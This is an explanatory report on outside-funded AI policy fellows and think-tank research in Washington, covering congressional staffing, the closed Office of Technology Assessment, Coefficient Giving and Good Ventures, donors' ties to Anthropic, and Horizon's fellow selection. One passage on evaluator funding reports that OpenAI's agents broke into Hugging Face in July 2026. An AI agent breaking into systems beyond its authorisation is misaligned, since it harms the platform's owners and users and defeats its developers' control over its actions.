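# Outside-funded AI policy staff and research in Washington: who pays, how it works, and what influence can be shown

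## Why Congress relies on technical staff paid by others

Some of the people who advise members of the United States Congress on artificial intelligence are paid by outside organisations instead of Congress. These people, called fellows, are specialists who work in a government office or think tank for a fixed term, usually one or two years. The legislator's office, committee, agency or think tank where a fellow works is called the host office. Placement organisations are nonprofits that recruit, train and pay fellows and help them find a host office. Examples are the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Foundations, individual donors and technology companies supply much of the money. Some of the same donors also pay for research at think tanks, which study policy questions outside government and publish recommendations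 for readers such as congressional staff.

Congressional offices accept this help because they have few staff and little money, and because in 1995 Congress closed the only agency it had created to advise it on technology.

### Inside a congressional office

Every representative and senator has a personal office, where legislative assistants, supervised by a legislative director, each cover several subjects. They read bills, meet lobbyists and constituents, write memos and brief the member before votes. Committees, where members hold hearings and amend bills before the full chamber votes, have separate staffs, one answering to the chair and another to the senior member of the minority party. Committee staff tend to specialise more. When a member wants a bill, staff decide what it should do, and attorneys in the chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel turn that into statutory language.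 The attorneys do not choose the policy, so staff have to work out which AI models a bill should cover or which tests a developer should run, with help from whomever they can reach.

In 2025, House members had an average of $1,928,107 each for staff, travel, mail, district rent and supplies, the same as in 2023, according to *Congressional Salaries and Allowances* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research arm. A House member may employ no more than 18 permanent staff, a limit that dates from 1975, plus up to four people in categories such as part-time staff and paid interns. Senators have more money, an average of $4,664,423 in fiscal year 2026, according to Senate appropriators. The service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026) reports median 2025 pay of $80,110 for House legislative assistants and $122,657 for legislative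 directors, both in 2026 dollars.

Median pay for legislative assistants rose by almost 18% after inflation between 2016 and 2025. But Congress still cannot match the salaries and stock that AI companies offer, according to *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, a June 2026 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

How fast staff leave depends on the measure used. The think tank New America put the average stay in a job at about three years, a figure cited by Quorum, which sells software for tracking legislation. Hetrick (2023), in *Despite improvement, last year's staff turnover was still among the House's worst*, used LegiStorm salary data and found turnover 55% higher in 2021 than in 2020. The 2022 rate was still the second worst since at least 2001, although the House had raised office budgets by 21%. Hetrick dates a slow decline in retention to about 2009. But Congressional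 Research Service analysts found that median time in post in House members' offices was unchanged between 2006 and 2016 for 13 job titles, and longer for three. Three years is a short time to learn a technical field, but the evidence that retention has steadily worsened over a long period is weaker than people usually claim. Some of those who leave also take their knowledge into lobbying. LegiStorm (2026) counted a record 866 members and staff who left Congress to lobby in 2025, 60% more than the year before.

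Offices have grown used to temporary labour. Omar Awan, who spent 22 years in House administration and now runs a staffing-data project called HillClimbers, counted 1,883 staff assistants, legislative correspondents and aides in 2016 and 1,574 in 2025. *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, also by Awan, calculates that interns and other non-permanent staff now supply about 19% of the capacity of House members' offices, nearly as much as the legislative staff at 21%. *Testimony of Omar Awan* (2026), given to House appropriators, describes offices that had to move funds around mid-year to meet payroll. An experienced engineer whose salary somebody else pays is attractive to an office in that position.

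### The technical office that Congress closed

Congress once paid for its own technical advice. In the 1960s members complained that most of what they knew about a new technology came from the executive branch, which was usually also asking for money to fund it. Senator Edward Bartlett objected in 1963 that committees took expert testimony from the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its budget. In 1972 Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. Critics now make much the same complaint about AI companies.

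Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Its board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, plus the director, who had no vote. Committee chairs, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could request a study. Congress capped the staff at 143 for most of the office's last decade, and they relied heavily on contractors. Their studies set out policy options without recommending one. Over about two decades the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers, memoranda and other products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995.

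Critics had three main complaints about the office. Supporters as well as opponents said it was too slow, because a full study could take 18 months or more and Congress had sometimes already decided by then. Some critics said it duplicated work done elsewhere in the legislative branch. Republicans also suspected it of making liberal positions look scientific, especially in its work on President Reagan's missile defence plan. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality controls but accused one of its divisions of putting the political goal of discrediting missile defence ahead of balanced analysis.

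In 1995, amid a wider push to shrink government, Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment but never repealed the law that created it. Representative Ron Packard, who led the case for closure in the House, conceded that the office had "good, solid professionals" but argued that other agencies could do the work, or that Congress could contract it out. The House Appropriations Committee named the National Academy of Sciences, university programmes and "a variety of private sector institutions" as alternatives. Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon professor, argued in 2006 that these were poor substitutes. He said that the National Academies tend to recommend a course of action, whereas members want their options weighed, that universities seldom deliver in time for a decision, and that members have to suspect any outside author of an undisclosed agenda.

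The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, took over part of the work. It wrote 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019, at Congress's direction, it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 analysts and a plan to reach 140. In 2026 the team had more than 100, according to Transformer. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Williams Brown, 2026) lists 44 assessments finished or under way since 2019. Eight have artificial intelligence in the title, and three of those are on generative AI: its commercial development, its training techniques and data, and its environmental and human effects. None of the titles refers to people losing control of advanced systems.

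The team's future depends on GAO, its parent agency, which is shrinking. GAO's budget has been flat since fiscal year 2024, and even the increase it requested for 2027 would leave it with about 10% fewer staff than at the end of 2024. In 2025 House members tried to cut its funding nearly in half. Gene Dodaro, then its head, warned that the cut would eliminate at least 2,200 jobs and reverse the effort to build in-house science expertise, MeriTalk reported. The attempt failed, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax.

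Cost explains little of this. Congress appropriated $7.258 billion to the legislative branch for fiscal year 2026 (Brudnick 2026, *Legislative Branch Appropriations*). Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology think tank, estimates that an equivalent of the old office would now cost closer to $100 million a year. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Transformer that Congress can fund its support agencies at any level it likes, but that voters tend to assume it is already overstaffed.

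### From health fellows to AI fellows

Outside groups were paying for fellows before the closure. AAAS, a science society, has placed scientists in Congress and federal agencies for about fifty years, and had more than 270 there in 2023. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health philanthropy, brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year at a time.

Travis Moore modelled TechCongress on the health programme, he told Roll Call (*Trading startups for statutes*, 2026). Around 2013, as legislative director to Representative Henry Waxman, he had to work out Waxman's position on a bill about sharing cyber-threat information. Nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, so he ended up asking a large technology company. That left him "deeply uncomfortable", he told Politico (Bordelon, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, 2023). Moore founded TechCongress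 in late 2015 with money from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and later gave up corporate funding. By early 2026, TechCongress had placed 140 people.

Fellows do ordinary staff work. TechCongress says they write letters and memos, do research, and staff hearings and meetings. Victoria Houed, who applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection, worked in the office of the Speaker of the House and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. The old technology office could not have replaced that kind of help. It gave briefings and informal advice, but it mainly produced long studies for committees, while a fellow is in the room when a member asks what a clause means. Moore blames the office's closure in 1995 for much of the current shortage, but small office staffs seem to explain at least as well why members want fellows in particular.

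Fellowships focused on AI began appearing in 2022. Horizon placed fellows with money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. In 2023, AAAS added six AI fellows in Senate offices, and AI companies paid part of the cost. The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship instead trains mid-career people who already work in Congress or the administration.

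None of these programmes solves the problem of turnover. Kosar told Bordelon that fellows typically leave Congress within a year or two, so each new cohort has to bring the knowledge in again. Moore said two-thirds of his fellows would like to stay and just under a third are able to.

### Two kinds of worry about AI

Open Philanthropy's money came with an argument about which dangers Congress should attend to first. The organization grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Its adherents compare causes by how many people are affected, how neglected the problem is and how likely they are to make a difference. By these criteria, even a modest probability of human extinction matters a great deal, so part of the movement prioritizes catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control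 or extinction. Many people who share this worry have no connection with the movement, and a fellow does not become an effective altruist by accepting a salary that its donors fund.

Others want Congress to start with harms from AI systems already in use, such as bias, fraud, loss of privacy and lost jobs. Turner Lee (2025), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that much of the discrimination in AI systems' output comes from their training data. A legislator persuaded by this will look to bias audits, privacy law and consumer protection. One who fears catastrophe may look to safety tests before release, or to licensing, which would require a company to get government permission to develop or release an advanced system. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi took a similar position at a hearing on China, saying that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until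 we know it's safe" (quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*).

A legislator can worry about both AI's present harms and its catastrophic risks, and some measures, such as independent testing, can address both. The two camps disagree about which deserves lawmakers' limited attention and about who gains. Critics of the catastrophic-risk camp say that it distracts lawmakers from people whom AI already hurts, and that licensing would favor large companies that can afford to comply. The camp replies that Congress has to act before the evidence is complete because a catastrophe would leave no second chance to get the rules right. The dispute matters for fellowships because a donor who thinks one danger matters most can pay for people who know that field, without telling them what to conclude.

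### More bills, and the same small offices

Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 bills on AI in 2026, by Transformer's count in June. These bills matter to Congress because its members are arguing over pre-emption, a federal law that would prevent states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a framework of nearly 270 pages for governing the most advanced models. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, says congressional staff tell him that their boss "wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. Congress also has to write more of the detail in its laws, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, because the Supreme Court has limited how far agencies may fill gaps in broad statutes.

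Obernolte, who once founded a video game company, has been less worried than most about lawmakers' limited technical knowledge. He told Fortune (2024) that they regularly vote on complicated legal, financial and health questions, and suggested that Medicare's rules are harder to understand than computers. He is right that members need not be engineers. Moore would answer that Congress has its own people to ask about health care but not about technology.

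Companies are ready to explain the technology to Congress. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google spent $16.5 million, on all subjects, not only AI. Meta's spending was more than thirteen times the average House member's annual office budget. As Hammond observes, Nvidia employs plenty of people who understand chips. It also sells the chips whose export Congress is trying to regulate.

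Moore argues that a fellow who already understands the technology does not have to call a company to have it explained, and can tell when a lobbyist's claim is wrong. This makes fellows, in his words, "firmer checks on special interests". Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, sees company-funded fellows as a source of the same industry influence that Moore wants to avoid. He told Bordelon that most people would be concerned if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee. The objection also applies to a foundation with strong views on AI policy, even if it has nothing to sell. Both men could be right about the same fellow, who might see through a chipmaker's argument but also steer the office towards the risks that a donor cares about. To judge whether outside-funded staff free an office from lobbyists' advice or give outside interests another way in,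 one has to know who pays, what the payers want and whether host offices act differently as a result.

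## Who funds the networks, and what the funders stand to gain

Much of the philanthropic money for AI policy in Washington comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. They give through Good Ventures, a private foundation they set up in 2011. Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, which reports a conversation with Tuna. The people who choose its grants work for Coefficient Giving, a limited liability company with several tax-exempt affiliates. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, when it began offering free advice to any donor with a large sum to give away. The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice* reported that outside donors had already given more than $300 million on its recommendation, mostly to global health.

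### How much Coefficient Giving spends

The published totals are hard to reconcile. The Associated Press put Coefficient's giving at more than $4 billion in November 2025. A year later, its story *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, carried by KSL, put it at more than $8 billion. Good Ventures' annual tax returns, collected in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, add up to only about $1.63 billion in charitable disbursements from 2013 to June 2024. The rest must have been paid later or through other entities, or been promised but not yet paid. In July 2026, for example, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money to global health charities, to $1 billion.

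Most of this money goes to causes other than AI. Good Ventures provided $203.4 million for international development in 2024, according to the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles*. That equals more than half of what the foundation disbursed in the year to June 2024. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety at more than $580 million, or about a seventh of the $4 billion total. Good Ventures' largest grants of 2024 included $20.5 million to the RAND Corporation, $17.89 million to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and $11.84 million to Horizon, according to *Good Ventures Foundation*, an entry in GrantExec's grants database.

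Coefficient is open about wanting government to act on a particular set of AI risks, and it thinks its money has already helped. Tuna told the Chronicle that bias and lost jobs deserve attention, but Coefficient will keep spending most of its AI money on the dangers it considers largest, such as an autonomous system that designs a deadly pathogen. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in 2024 that without its grantees "policymakers would have been slower to act" on AI. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves."

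### Other donors, for and against stricter rules

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplies most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, chiefly to groups working on catastrophic risk. Tallinn also helped found the Future of Life Institute. Most of the institute's money came from one gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, worth about $665 million on paper when it arrived. The institute's demands are blunter than Coefficient's. In 2023 the institute organised an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months, and in 2025 it collected signatures for a ban on building superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists agree that it can be done safely.

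Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, worries more about China. His philanthropies committed $125 million to AI research grants in 2022, and he finances the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of its rivals in technology. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thinks Open Philanthropy copied Schmidt's methods. He described both as "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding" in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an October 2023 Politico investigation.

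Some older foundations focus first on the harms AI is already causing. In November 2023 ten of them announced more than $200 million for AI that serves the public interest. They included the Ford Foundation, the Knight Foundation, which is best known for supporting journalism, and Omidyar Network, which is funded by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. In October 2025 Ford, Omidyar and eight other funders pledged $500 million over five years through a programme called Humanity AI. The pledge is nearly as much as Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in a decade, but it also covers education, culture and work, and only some of the money will reach anyone in Congress.

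Businesses and their investors supply much of the money on the other side. Meta was the founding funder of the American Edge Project, which campaigns against rules that it says would weaken American technology companies. Charles Koch, whose fortune comes from the industrial company Koch Industries, has long supported free-market research at places such as the Mercatus Center, where scholars argue that heavy regulation would slow useful inventions. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns stakes in many AI companies, helps fund a super PAC, a political committee that can spend without limit on elections. These donors say they want faster innovation and one national set of rules instead of fifty state ones. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz would also make money from such policies, and neither has promised to give the proceeds to charity.

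### Where the donor's name drops out

The money that pays a fellow's salary usually passes through several organisations. Moskovitz and Tuna give to Good Ventures, which received $801 million in contributions in the year to June 2024. Coefficient's staff recommend a grant to Horizon, and Good Ventures pays it. Horizon then pays a fellow, who works in a senator's office. An interested person can still follow a chain of this length, because Open Philanthropy described the fellowship on its website and Horizon publishes biographies of its fellows.

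The original donors are much harder to identify when their money passes through one more organization. Horizon contributed $150,000 to the AI fellowship that AAAS began in 2023. A fellow in that programme introduces herself to colleagues as an AAAS fellow. If somebody asks who supports the fellowship, AAAS can truthfully name Horizon, and the person would then have to ask who supports Horizon to learn about Moskovitz and Tuna.

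Nor could anyone prove that the $150,000 was originally theirs, because money from a nonprofit's different donors mixes in one account. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. When Politico asked Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, what share of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy, he did not answer.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, saw the use of Horizon as an apparent attempt to hide where the money came from. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts on Capitol Hill through a foundation that looked independent. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, gave a more mundane explanation, that Horizon's founders worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own legal entity.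 Open Philanthropy also advertised the fellowship, which is hard to reconcile with deliberate concealment. But the case for Skaggs's remedy, full disclosure of where fellows come from, does not depend on intent, because when each organisation names only the one that paid it, the original donor is no longer visible after two or three steps.

Intermediaries can also obscure who funds journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism plans to give newsrooms $10 million by the end of 2027 (Tani, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, 2026). Tarbell also publishes Transformer, whose editors disclose that Coefficient is their primary funder, for instance in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). A newspaper with a Tarbell grant would be one step further from Coefficient, and its readers might see only Tarbell's name. The Associated Press addresses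 this problem with a one-sentence disclosure below its philanthropy coverage, naming both the Lilly Endowment, which provides the money, and The Conversation, through which the AP receives it.

### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026 the Washington Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which argued that allies of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, pay for organisations that warn the public about AI. Critics have made versions of this charge since 2023. The ties are real, but several of those that critics cite have ended.

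| Tie | Began | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI | 2017 | Over; the grant bought no shares |
| Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, on OpenAI's board | 2017 | Ended in 2021 |
| Moskovitz's personal investment in Anthropic | 2021 | He and Tuna moved the stake to a nonprofit in 2025 |
| Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, on Anthropic's board | By 2023 | Ended in 2024 |
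| Jason Matheny, head of RAND, as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | September 2023 | Ended in December 2023 |
| Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president | Before Anthropic's founding | Continues; he has left Open Philanthropy and works at Anthropic |

Moskovitz also had business ties to OpenAI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, and Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both companies in 2023.

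In 2023 Karnofsky directed AI strategy at the funder while his wife, Amodei, ran the company. Both now work for the company and own part of it. Amodei's disclosed holding of about 241 million shares includes options and stock units that belong to her husband, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a summary of the prospectus. Karnofsky no longer chooses Coefficient's grants, but he helped build the organization and hired or worked with many of the people who now make those decisions.

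Three policy donors, Moskovitz, Tallinn and Schmidt, bought Anthropic shares early, in a $124 million investment round that Tallinn led in 2021. If Moskovitz's purchase compromises Coefficient, the same concern applies to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt's think tank.

These early investors have a large interest in the value of Anthropic's shares but little power over what the company does. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its stock market listing, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors.

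### What Good Ventures holds

Moskovitz promised in 2023 that any returns from Anthropic would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work." A spokesperson told The New York Times that he and Tuna transferred their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The spokesperson did not name the nonprofit.

It may or may not be Good Ventures. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for the year to June 2023 does not list shares in Anthropic, though it does list shares in other private companies, including $88.9 million of Impossible Foods, which makes meat substitutes, and $27 million of Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company. The foundation could have held an indirect interest in Anthropic through its $173 million in venture capital or $847 million in private equity, which it did not break down. The newest return on ProPublica covers the year to June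 2024, before the transfer. The prospectus does not settle the question either, because a company going public must name its directors, its top executives and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares, but not smaller outside investors.

There is no public evidence that Good Ventures owns Anthropic stock directly, and any figure for the value of its holding is a guess. Critics talk mostly about Anthropic, but Good Ventures' publicly available 2023 tax return shows large investments in other companies that gain from AI. It owned $281 million of Microsoft, $278 million of Nvidia, $226 million of the chipmaker TSMC and $193 million of Alphabet, Google's parent. Together these made up about a sixth of its $5.86 billion in assets. It also had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by that autumn.

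### How a rising share price changes the grant budget

US private foundations must pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year. Good Ventures disbursed $377 million in the year to June 2024, about 5.5% of its average assets. Because this is close to the minimum, a lasting rise in the value of its investments would soon require it to make more grants.

If a foundation had owned 0.1% of Anthropic in February 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, the holding would have been worth $380 million and added about $19 million to the foundation's required annual payout. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If new shares had not diluted the holding, it would then have been worth $1.5 billion and required payouts of $75 million a year, a fifth of what Good Ventures disbursed in the year to June 2024.

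The money would not all go to AI policy, and the foundation could choose to spend it on malaria. Other kinds of nonprofit have no 5% rule, so if the unnamed recipient is one of them, it might leave the stake untouched for years. A falling share price would shrink the budget by the same arithmetic, which would hurt anyone who had hired staff expecting more money. The recipient could end most of this dependence by selling the shares and buying a broad mix of investments, and whether it does so will be better evidence of the conflict of interest than Moskovitz's pledge is.

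### The money expected from the AI listings

Anthropic's own staff may later give much larger sums. Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets and between $37 billion and $100 billion a year in intended giving. Berger uses a figure of about $40 billion a year, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). These are projections, and the $37 billion is a tenth of the $370 billion. Foundations that paid out only the legal minimum would give half as much.

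Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer valued the pledges at $37.8 billion in March 2026. Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* put them at $86.8 billion in October, and at the listing price they were worth $112 billion. The increase over those eight months came from a higher share price, not new pledges, and the price could fall before the founders give the shares away.

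Very little of the pledged wealth is cash so far. Each founder planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the offering, or 1.4% of their holding, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their stock until spring 2027. Charitable consultants said in Mint's *New AI millionaires want wealth advisers who can help give their money away* that AI founders have made only a handful of major gifts. Ben Morton Wright, who runs a philanthropy consultancy and admires the founders' pledge, told Spear's that he was "not seeing hard evidence of billions being committed."

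Anthropic has also said it will put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, pointed out in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that the fund is a limited liability company and need not give anything away. Dean said Anthropic could take the money back. Counting the fund as philanthropy seems premature.

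Donors sometimes keep the right to vote shares they have given away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, can still vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor take a tax deduction immediately and choose the charities later.

Even a small part of this money would change Coefficient's position. Semafor calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new giving. Berger says Coefficient might grow a lot but does not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role." Until now the worry has been that a donor to Coefficient also owned part of an AI company. If Anthropic's founders become major donors, the people who run the company will be funding an organisation that supports some of its watchdogs.

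### Does the money create a conflict of interest?

In 2023, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and that fellows should not work on issues in which their backers have a policy interest. Levine called it "misguided" to think that money motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees.

Levine's argument about personal profit is the more convincing one. Open Philanthropy was paying for AI safety work by 2017, four years before Anthropic existed, so the Anthropic shares cannot explain why it began funding this work. Moskovitz later promised to give the gains away and, according to his spokesperson, transferred the stake itself to a nonprofit. Outsiders cannot verify the transfer until the nonprofit is named.

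It is less clear that these policies would have made Anthropic richer. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, shared the critics' view that licensing would entrench the largest companies. Levine replied that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden only companies with vast resources, and spare start-ups and independent researchers. Either could be right, depending on how Congress wrote the law. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over more revenue, which supports Raji, but exempting smaller developers would remove most of that advantage. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners." This suggests that Anthropic did not want licensing, even if Open Philanthropy's grantees were promoting it for the company's benefit.

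Good Ventures' other shares do not predict its grantees' views very well either. Nvidia was one of its largest holdings, yet analysts at think tanks Good Ventures supports have argued for tighter controls on chip exports, which would reduce Nvidia's sales.

The critics still have a case about the foundation's budget, which Levine does not answer. A programme officer who will never own an Anthropic share may still know that next year's grants depend on the company doing well. Grantees may know it too, and may hesitate to attack a company whose success pays for their field. No one has shown that this has softened anyone's work. But the pressure is ordinary and does not require anyone to be greedy. Universities and newspapers face it from their own donors and advertisers.

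### Who pays the evaluators

The pressure would matter most for the nonprofits that check AI companies' work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then brought in two such nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR. Stan reports that Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and concludes that independent scrutiny of advanced AI now depends on the share prices of the companies under scrutiny.

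The charge is partly right about Redwood, which does take the money it is said to take. But Coefficient made the grant before Anthropic went public, mostly from a fortune that began with Facebook, so the growth of such funding depends on the listings more than Redwood's existing funding does. The Hugging Face investigation is also a poor test of the charge. Redwood was examining OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so a bias towards its funder's friends would have made it harsher on OpenAI. A fairer test would be how Redwood treats a comparable failure at Anthropic.

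METR's largest publicly announced gift, about $17 million in 2024, came through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many philanthropists. METR says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free model access and computing credits. Declining payment protects METR's budget from a company that dislikes its findings, but that company can still refuse to let METR test its next model.

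## How a foundation-funded fellow reaches a congressional office

The Horizon Institute for Public Service takes about a year to place an applicant in a congressional office. Someone who applied by the end of August 2026 can expect an answer by the end of November, trains from January to March, looks for a host office in April and May, and starts work in the summer of 2027. A donor could affect who applies, whom Horizon picks, what it teaches them, and who hires them, without ever giving a fellow an instruction.

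### From a hiring problem to a nonprofit

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, had a doctorate in political science and a few months' experience as a contractor at OpenAI. He joined the team that launched CSET, the Georgetown think tank, in 2019, and helped hire its staff. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that many applicants knew a great deal about AI but had never worked in policy, which made hiring them risky. It was often easier to hire a policy person and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot looked for programmes to send the technical applicants to and found very few.

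He already knew some of Open Philanthropy's staff because it was CSET's main funder. They agreed to pay nearly $3 million for a trial class in 2022, which Horizon's founders ran as consultants. The founders then moved the programme into a separate nonprofit, which spent $2.66 million in its first year. Horizon's tax return, signed in September 2023 and reproduced on the site Civic Intelligence, lists only two employees and three voting board members, one of whom was independent.

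Much larger sums followed. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, compiled from foundations' tax returns, lists a grant of $11,837,990 from Good Ventures under 2023. This is almost certainly the same $11.84 million that GrantExec's database lists under 2024, since Good Ventures' accounting year runs from July to June and either year could be right. Anyone adding up Horizon's income from such databases could easily count the grant twice.

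Grantable also lists $6,451,344 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022. That foundation manages donor-advised funds for many of the richest people in technology, and the entry does not identify the account holder. The money may have come from Moskovitz and Tuna or from a donor with very different views.

Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. That may well be true if one counts donors rather than dollars. The Guardian of Angels Foundation gave $125,000 in 2023, the Packard Foundation $75,000 in 2024, and the Maurice Amado Foundation $25,000 over the two years. Good Ventures' grant was nearly 95 times the largest of these. In 2023, Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine would not say how much the organization had spent on fellows since the first grant, saying the number was "in flux". It is unclear what share of Horizon's budget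 Coefficient supplies today.

Zwetsloot says Horizon turns down prospective donors who appear to want the fellowship to produce specific policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy could pass that test because, although it wanted the government to take catastrophic risk more seriously, nobody has produced evidence that it tied its grants to a bill. A stricter rule that excluded any donor with views on AI policy would protect Horizon better but would probably leave it with very few donors.

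### Who applies

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a repost of Horizon's announcement for 2027, describes three levels of fellow. Junior fellows usually have less than three years of full-time experience and no doctorate, and can work only in think tanks. The middle level, called "fellow", is for people with a doctorate or at least three years of relevant work. A new senior level is for people with at least 12 years of experience, including leadership. Applicants choose between tracks for Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. They need no policy experience, but Horizon expects them to know their technical subject.

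The Horizon Fellowship has been advertised both inside and outside the effective altruism movement. The movement's website listed the 2026 round twice as *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, once under AI safety, information security and biosecurity, and once under global catastrophic risks. These labels may have been the website's choice and not Horizon's. A post called *Want to work on US emerging tech policy* promoted the programme on LessWrong, a forum whose members have debated AI catastrophe for many years. Rutgers and Binghamton advertised the 2027 round to their students, most of whom presumably have no connection with effective altruism.

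Even if Horizon's selectors ignored applicants' beliefs completely, the class would still reflect the views of the people who applied. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the applicants came from websites like LessWrong and half from university careers offices, and that 80% of the first group and 30% of the second thought catastrophe was the most important risk. If the two groups were equally well qualified, about 55% of the class would hold that view.

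Horizon's choice of subjects also limits who becomes a fellow. In 2023 nearly all its fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, and one worked on space. A programme for technologists could instead have focused on privacy or the government's old computer systems. Not all fellows study catastrophes, though. Zwetsloot's examples of their work included auditing AI tools for equity and researching technology infrastructure in Africa, and one fellow helped run the federal programme that sent out free COVID tests and masks.

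### Does Horizon select for belief?

Applicants answer written questions, give references, attend interviews and complete a short paid work test. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both say they do not screen people for their beliefs about long-term AI risk.

Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found a Google document that is in tension with this. In the document, which it last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy described the fellowship as open to people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. It added that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. By the time Politico published, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer contained this language.

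The document is the best public evidence for the charge of selection by belief, but it is ambiguous. Someone who had spent years rebutting predictions of extinction could truthfully claim an interest in the risk without believing it is large. But an applicant who read those words would probably not think they described a sceptic, and an ambitious one would know what to emphasise. Levine said that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement" even while it hosted the fellowship. That could be true of individual decisions, but Open Philanthropy maintained a public description of the people the programme wanted.

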